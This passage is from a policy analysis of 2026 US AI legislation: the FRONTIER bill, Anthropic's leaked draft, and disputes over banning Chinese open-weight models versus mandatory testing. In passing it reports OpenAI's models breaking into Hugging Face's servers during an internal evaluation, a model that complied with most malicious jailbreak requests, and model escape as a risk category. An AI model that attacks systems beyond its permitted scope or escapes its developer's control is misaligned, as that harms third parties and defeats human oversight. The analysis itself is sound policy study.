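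The bill is also somewhat unclear about companies that adapt other people's open models. It counts the operations used in the original training run as well as in later fine-tuning. On one reading, a small company that makes a minor adjustment to a published frontier model becomes a frontier developer and has to file the same reports. SB 1047's final version handled this better by saying how much fine-tuning a company had to do before it counted as a developer.

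The FRONTIER bill, introduced on 23 July, has uncertain prospects. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to the headline of *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described FRONTIER as a proposal at the start of November. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, but the shape of any AI legislation remained unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

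### An emergency order after the weights are public

FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if the danger left no time to give it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

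Such an order could work well against an open developer if it were issued before release. The Secretary can restrict particular "channels of access", so the order could forbid publishing the weights while still letting people use the model through the developer's own interface. The order must also state what would end it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, so a developer that retrained its model to be safer would have a way to publish it.

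After release, the order could do much less. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. The developer would have to take down its own copy of the weights, and a hosting company that kept offering the developer's official download might count as participating. But the order would not bind someone who had already downloaded the model and has no connection with the developer.

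By default, the order also applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This provision mainly stops the developer and its partners from releasing the same model under another name, because the order still binds the same people. It does not reach every copy in circulation, and the European Commission's power to ask a developer to recall a model has the same limit.

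The developer could even use the spread of copies to get the order lifted. The Secretary must rescind an order once the restricted activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk, so if thousands of other people already offer the same file, the developer can argue that restoring its own download page adds almost nothing to the danger.

The government needs to hear about a dangerous open model before its release, but under the tiers, a smaller developer's first compulsory notice may be its public report, which it can publish at the same time as the weights. Verification organisations must tell the Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, but only very large developers have to hire one. Large developers must also send the government regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The early warnings therefore come mostly from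 large companies, many of which run closed models that they could still switch off later.

The bill handles marginal risk more carefully. It doesn't count information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, but only if the other source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that an earlier foundation model gives the same instructions.

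### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It has much in common with FRONTIER, including outside evaluators and limits on state laws. But to stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

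Hashim (2026) gives the most detailed criticism in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. He objects that evaluators could certify themselves, that the court would not defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and that states could not suspend models because of catastrophic risk. None of these provisions depends on whether a developer publishes its weights.

They could still affect open and closed models differently. Suppose the government takes a month to win a court case over a closed model. The model may do harm during that month, but the developer can then switch it off. If an open developer publishes its weights during the same month, winning achieves very little. The slower procedure therefore gives open developers more freedom than FRONTIER would. That would be an odd proposal from Anthropic if its main aim were to hold back open rivals.

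The draft's likely coverage supports the same conclusion. The Chinese commentary *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (Chen, 2026) traces the draft to a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework would cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Chen counts only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI above that threshold. By this count, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot would have no duties. Chen nevertheless argues that the draft favours established companies, because newcomers would have to buy an expensive "ticket". That may be true for a company about to cross the threshold, but a newcomer would have no compliance costs until it does.

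The more serious suspicion is that the draft protects Anthropic from the government. In June the Commerce Department ordered a suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 without going to court, and the draft would stop any agency from doing that. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious administration. Anthropic had also softened its position on evaluators. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that governments and industry should set standards for them, but the draft gives the Commerce Department no power to do so.

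The cost-incidence test would miss this, because the complaint is that the draft burdens everyone too little. Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture fits the accusation better. The evidence is mixed, though, since Hashim also thinks the draft's rules on company security and automated AI research improve on FRONTIER, and those rules would burden Anthropic too. Lau and colleagues report that after the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws and reconsider the risk thresholds.

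### Dangerous developers below the line

These laws and bills mostly burden large companies and spare small ones, the opposite of what people who worry about regulatory capture expect. They can therefore miss a smaller developer whose model is capable and poorly guarded.

DeepSeek shows how this can happen. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a model at six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, a model it released in December 2024, so the estimate is

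6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a third as much computing as the European threshold and a thirtieth as much as the American one. DeepSeek built its R1 models on V3, including the one that complied with most of the malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test. None of the American texts would have covered that model unless later training added an enormous amount of computing.

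That was not necessarily a mistake. Poor safeguards do little harm if a model has few dangerous abilities, and DeepSeek's models were behind the best closed ones. But open models have since become much better at hacking, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. So a threshold that excluded only fairly harmless models in 2025 may exclude dangerous ones a few years later.

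FRONTIER handles this badly. It requires the official in charge to set thresholds that include the developers who present catastrophic risk, but allows that official only to raise them. If a model trained with 10^25 operations became dangerous, the official could not extend the law to cover it. States would have trouble filling the gap, because the bill bars them from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The June draft would have limited state laws for three years, but the July bill sets no end date.

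Money thresholds can also miss developers of powerful models. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. At that price, a developer could do nine such runs in three years and stay below FRONTIER's $1 billion line for large developers. In practice, salaries, experiments and failed runs would use up much of the budget, but the developer could still train a powerful model. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of danger when a company gives its model away. If two developers released equally capable models, the one that published its weights might earn much less and so have fewer duties.

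There is still a good case for size thresholds. The largest developers' models usually reach new abilities first, as closed models did with the jumps in hacking ability in April 2026. These developers also have more users, and more people working on models that nobody outside the company has seen. A regulator with a small staff can examine five or ten companies properly, but not every startup that adapts a model. Companies can also check their spending and computing against a threshold before they begin training, whereas they can test for dangerous capabilities only after they have built something to test.

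The sponsors of FRONTIER also make an argument about competition. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin says that tying coverage to spending lets smaller companies build technology without "unnecessary federal red tape". This is a strong reason to exempt a company that spends a few thousand dollars adapting a model, but a much weaker reason to exempt one that can afford a $100 million training run. If thorough testing cost $1 million, an invented figure, it would add 1% to the cost of that run.

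The thresholds therefore work reasonably well for routine duties such as annual audits and registration, where a missed company can catch up later. They work less well for the decision to publish weights, which nobody can reverse. Congress could require developers to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before publishing it, whatever their revenue. It could also copy the European power to designate a dangerous model below that threshold. CAISI already tests open models from companies of all sizes, so it could supply much of the evidence for such a designation. If the model is already public, though, the evidence would come too late to stop its release and could affect only the developer's next one.

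## Were the 2026 proposals on open-weight models aimed at a risk or at rivals?

California, New York and Congress wrote their rules for companies that develop AI models. In July 2026 some US officials considered a rule that would instead stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. K3 was cheap and came close to the best American models on many tasks. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration was showing signs it might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

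Officials had tried to restrict Chinese models before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials, who feared the restrictions would stifle innovation, blocked these efforts, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site that summarised the Axios report.

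The government then added a second complaint. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using export-controlled Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, writing that "open source is not open season on American IP". TechRadar reported that Moonshot denied the accusation. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) pointed out that this complaint concerned fraudulent accounts and restricted chips. It would have been just as serious if Moonshot had kept K3's weights secret.

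### The open letter and its late signers

On Friday 24 July, 25 companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open models, which had 235 signatories by early August. The signatories argued that open weights let more people build on advanced AI, make the market more competitive and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, but argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They also defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted the government to deal with its unlawful uses through narrower legal and commercial measures.

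OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models, did not sign on Friday. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend.

OpenAI's stated position was that open and closed models both have a role. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress showed the United States needed a national framework for evaluating new models quickly and getting the best tools to defenders, and was not an argument against openness. The company had also published its own open model, gpt-oss. But according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic had both urged the government to restrict Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had argued earlier in July that open-weight models discourage investment in the most advanced ones,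 though he may have been speaking only for himself. A company can welcome American open models and still want limits on Chinese ones, so OpenAI's signature is weak evidence of what it wanted done about K3.

Google had more obvious reasons to sign. It develops the open Gemma models and sells access to other companies' open models through its cloud business, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes. The New York Times reported that executives at Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would win over the White House and lock in their market position.

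### Amodei's answer

Anthropic never signed. On 27 July it published a statement in which Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States and using it for military dominance or repression. A ban on open weights would not prevent this, because the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret and shared only with its army and security services. His second fear was that people would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open models might be riskier here, but a ban on American businesses would not reach the attackers and would mainly shield American AI companies from competition.

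Instead, Anthropic asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customer control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years even if everything went well. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

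The chip limits would burden Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights, and would reduce sales for Nvidia and chip-equipment makers. Action against distillation would also fall mainly on Chinese developers, and would directly benefit Anthropic, an alleged victim of distillation. Advocates of open models told Axios that a broad rule could also restrict independently developed models.

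### The case against Anthropic

David Sacks was not persuaded and wrote of Anthropic, "They won't stop until they kneecap open source," in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, thought Anthropic had refused to sign because open weights competed with its business strategy.

Masnick (2026) criticized the statement in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a post on the technology site Techdirt whose headline went on to say that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He argued that restrictions would leave the world to build its software on Chinese models, because developers build on whatever is open and cheap. He rejected the claim that distillation is theft, comparing it to learning from someone else's answers, and found the complaint odd from a company that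 had paid a large settlement over pirated books.

Masnick also doubted that Moonshot could have distilled K3 from Fable 5 in time. The dates partly support him. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, took it offline a few days later and restored it on 1 July, so the public could use it for less than three weeks before Moonshot announced K3. In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named Moonshot among six Chinese developers that had distilled American models since at least late 2024. The summary of their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), refers to variants of Claude in general. This makes it more likely that Moonshot distilled some Claude model, but does not confirm that it distilled K3 from Fable 5.

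Anthropic had a lot to gain from a ban. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, nearly 180 times the $0.28 charged for DeepSeek's V4 Flash, according to figures in Forkast. Fable is much more capable, but many tasks don't need the better model. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to more than half by June 2026. Their share of the whole market may be much lower, because OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most companies do.

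The evidence that Anthropic sought a ban is weaker. One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models, but PPC Land's account of this does not name the labs. The New York Times reported that Anthropic wanted restrictions on Chinese rivals, which could mean limits on chips and distillation. Amodei's denial is therefore consistent with what reporters found. But it covers only a ban on open weights, and a company can campaign hard against its Chinese competitors without asking for one.

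Masnick's argument is stronger because it doesn't assume secret lobbying. If Chinese developers lost both the chips and the distilled data, their open models would fall further behind, and Anthropic would face less competition even without a ban. But an American company that publishes its weights could still buy chips, and would benefit from weaker Chinese rivals much as Anthropic would. The requests on chips and distillation therefore look more like an attempt to hold back China than to hold back open models. Only the request for testing deals directly with what any developer, American or Chinese, releases.

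### What the government has done since

The general ban did not happen. In August the White House settled on a framework in which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. The framework says that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The administration had turned to making American models more competitive.

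The federal government did restrict what its own agencies may use. On 20 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on DeepSeek, and to remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies can ask for exceptions and that the signed order is dated 24 July, the day of the open letter. The order does not cover private or personal use, as Udinmwen (2026) explains in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory.

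Congress has considered going further. A bill from October would stop the whole federal government from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department and lists ten developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. It also covers models fine-tuned or distilled from theirs. Neither bill had become law by mid-October, when Zhou (2026) reviewed the policy in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou still expected a chilling effect, because a software company that sells to the government may avoid Chinese models in all its products.

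Anthropic got part of what it wanted on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a "loophole" (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). The rule restricts remote access to advanced American chips and servers (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Moonshot had allegedly used that kind of access.

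Four days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. The committees compared these models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, building an American alternative, and making companies list the models inside their products. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) counts 12 recommendations. The committees warned other businesses against Chinese models but did not propose a general ban.

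### The five tests applied

Nobody published the text of a general ban or of Anthropic's testing rule, so these results apply to the two measures as people described them. The danger is that someone will use a model in an attack.

| Test | Ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models | Mandatory testing of all highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trigger name the danger? | No. High confidence | Yes. Moderate confidence, because nobody has set the threshold |
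| Can a rival shed the burden by becoming safer? | No. High confidence | Mostly yes. Moderate confidence |
| Is the proposer bound if it creates the same danger? | No American developer would be. High confidence | Yes for released models, but perhaps not for internal ones. Moderate confidence |
| Would a lighter measure do as well? | Probably yes. Moderate confidence | Unclear. Low confidence |
| Do people with no stake find the same danger? | Yes, but the ban would barely reduce it. High confidence for hacking | Yes for hacking, with high confidence. Less certain for biology |

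### Why the ban does badly

The ban would depend on where a developer is based and whether it publishes its weights. An American company could not legally use a weak Chinese model to sort customer complaints, but it could use a much more dangerous American model. Moonshot later removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, but making its models safer would not have exempted them from the ban. The ban also would not have applied to OpenAI, whose closed models had broken into Hugging Face's servers the same month.

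Two independent evaluators, AISI and CAISI, concluded that the Chinese model K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. But a ban on business use would prevent almost none of those attacks, for the reason Amodei gave. The House committees' own example supports him, because no rule about what American companies may use would have stopped the attacker. In late September and early October, the attacker broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

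Officials also discussed forbidding American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. There is a stronger case that this version of the ban would reduce attacks, because K3 is so large that most people have to rent computers to run it. If the ban also kept American clouds from hosting the model, it would inconvenience some criminals, though they could still rent from a foreign company. A lighter rule could require American hosts to watch for attacks by anyone running a highly capable open model, wherever its developer is based. The hosts would then catch some attackers who would move to foreign hosts under a ban.

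A general ban would probably also be unenforceable. Stout explains that the Entity List restricts exports to a listed company but does not stop an American from downloading a public file. The main law on emergency economic powers exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions.

The ban is easier to defend as a response to a different danger. The House committees worry that Chinese models may behave in hidden ways that ordinary tests miss, and that American companies will come to depend on suppliers who answer to Beijing. American businesses are the potential victims here, so a rule about which models they use would at least apply to the right people. A developer's nationality is also a more reasonable proxy for this danger, because the concern is partly about who controls the developer. Even so, the committees did not think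 the danger justified a general ban. A restaurant app that loses access to a Chinese model can switch to another, whereas a hidden fault in a model that helps run a power grid could do serious harm. The committees' narrower recommendation fits that difference better than a general ban would. Even that recommendation would have a stronger case if someone had found such a fault in a leading Chinese model.

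The design of the general ban, judged as a rule against attacks, was therefore aimed at rivals. That was not necessarily the officials' motive. They may have sincerely feared Chinese AI and used the tools they already had.

### Why mandatory testing does better

Anthropic's proposal is based on what a model can do, so it would apply to Fable 5 as well as K3. A developer could publish a model that proved harmless, or filter the training data and try again if the model failed. The rule would therefore burden an open developer more than a closed one only if the open developer's model was dangerous without safeguards, which is when publication matters most.

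Much depends on details Amodei did not give, such as what would happen to a model that failed and how capable a model must be before the rule applies. The framework Anthropic published in June used computing and money thresholds that would apparently leave out Moonshot and DeepSeek, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to test all sufficiently capable models. Testers would also have to decide whether to measure closed models with their safeguards on. If they did, and measured open models after removing their refusals, a closed model could pass while an open model with the same underlying ability failed. That would be fair only if the closed developer's safeguards and security were good enough to justify the difference.

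Anthropic's request for tests "before release" also leaves a gap that favours closed developers, who can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If the aim is to prevent attacks, the duty to test should begin when a company first lets a highly capable model act on a connected computer.

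The hardest question is whether voluntary testing would work as well as a compulsory rule. AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights came out, even though no law required Moonshot to submit it. But a voluntary system can't stop a release, and the companies least worried about their reputation have the least reason to take part. A compulsory rule therefore has clear advantages for developers within reach of American courts, though not for Moonshot, which could still publish from China.

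The independent evidence for testing is good on hacking but thinner on biology, Amodei's main example. The House committees' strongest claim is that a new open model from Z.ai, which they call by its older name, Zhipu, could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That claim came from a company they describe only as an American frontier AI developer, which presumably competes with Z.ai. A government standards agency found only that the model was better at hacking than any earlier open model. The agency's finding is enough to justify testing the next model, but the company's claim would be a weak basis for banning this one until someone without a stake reproduces the result.

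On this evidence the testing proposal looks aimed at a risk. A badly chosen threshold could still turn it into something else.

### When the rules applied to Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June, about six weeks before Anthropic's statement, the government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government let a small group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

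Anthropic obeyed the order but called it disproportionate. It said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried the government, and that the precedent could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". About 100 security specialists asked the government to reverse the order because it took good tools away from defenders. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the models became unavailable and cited the ban as proof that customers could not rely on American AI.

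The Next Web found this embarrassing for Anthropic, because the open letter made much the same case a few weeks later. If restricting Fable 5 was pointless because other models could do the same things, then restricting K3 was pointless too, since four closed models had already completed the same simulated attack. The Next Web also gave Anthropic's best answer, that selling access to a model you control differs from giving it away forever. After the June order, Anthropic could cut off access to both models within a day or so and restore it when the government relented, whereas Moonshot could do neither with K3 after 27 July. The comparison with GPT-5.5 was also between two guarded models, while K3 was stronger than its real competitors among unguarded models.

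Anthropic's objection to the June order is therefore compatible with its later request for testing. The order was based on users' nationality, and a developer had no obvious way to satisfy it by making the model safer, so Anthropic could reject it and still welcome a test with a published standard. But according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, the dispute began when the White House identified a security vulnerability and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. The same kind of disagreement could arise under a testing law. Anthropic's July statement did not specify who should make the final decision, and the company's leaked draft later gave that role to a court.

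OpenAI had a similar experience. In late June it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. The risk analysis company RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI complied but did not want such vetting to become the usual practice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials, but did not say what they were. Both companies accepted government control of their own models for a few weeks and disliked it, as one would expect whether they were sincere or strategic.

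The Massachusetts bills are better evidence, because the two closed developers made different choices about a law that would bind them both. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, required public reports on the findings, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions. Anthropic could have waited for the lighter bill if it merely wanted to look responsible, but it backed the one that exposed it to unfavorable public reports and lawsuits.

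This is some of the better evidence that Anthropic means what it says about testing, but Anthropic already had outside organisations review parts of its work, so it may have expected to pay less to comply than OpenAI would. The federal draft Anthropic circulated in October would also have overridden some state laws, and critics found the draft's rules on evaluators too weak. OpenAI's choice does not show bad faith, since a company that wants one national framework has a reason to prefer modest state laws.

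Neither endorsement shows what Anthropic thinks of open models, but the six-month cycle would affect them differently from closed ones. A published model's weights never change, but people keep finding new ways to use them, so a later test could reveal a danger that the first one missed. A closed developer could then withdraw the model, while an open developer could only warn people.

### What the opponents had to gain

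The companies that opposed restrictions had money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs AI models, and Shepard (2026) points out that wider adoption of open models would increase those sales. The company had also put about $800 million into Reflection AI, an American developer of open models that signed the letter. Nvidia also disagreed with Anthropic over Anthropic's proposed chip limits, which would cost Nvidia sales in China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned in November, was the public face of the campaign. He and Amodei disagreed about what the country needed, and each recommended a policy that would help his own company.

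Microsoft, Google and Amazon signed, and all three rent out computers on which customers can run open models. Amazon and Google also run Anthropic's models in their data centres, so they earn money from both sides of the argument. DoorDash, which also signed, is one of three companies whose use of Chinese models the House committees investigated, and it would have had to replace those models under a ban. Investment firms such as Andreessen Horowitz fund start-ups that need cheap models. The individual critics also had possible interests. Sacks and Gurley are venture capitalists, and Kai-Fu Lee, who remarked that the missing signatures were more interesting than the others, founded 01.AI, a Chinese developer on the Senate's list.

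The letter's signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. Several of them sell computing, and none of the requests would impose a new duty on any signatory. By the standard people applied to Anthropic, these requests are at least as suspicious as a request for mandatory tests. The signatories could have offered something that cost them money. For instance, the cloud companies could have supported a duty to monitor customers who run the most capable open models on their machines. This would address the loss of control that the signatories concede in the letter, and developers could still publish weights.

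Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. He may be right about the companies, but the letter's claim that open models help defenders could still be true, and there is some evidence for it. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's models, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code. Hugging Face used the open GLM-5.2 instead to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web. The South Korean bank attacks are evidence that open models also help attackers. One incident on each side can't show which group benefits more, but investigators could count such cases over time without relying on the opinion of Nvidia or Anthropic.
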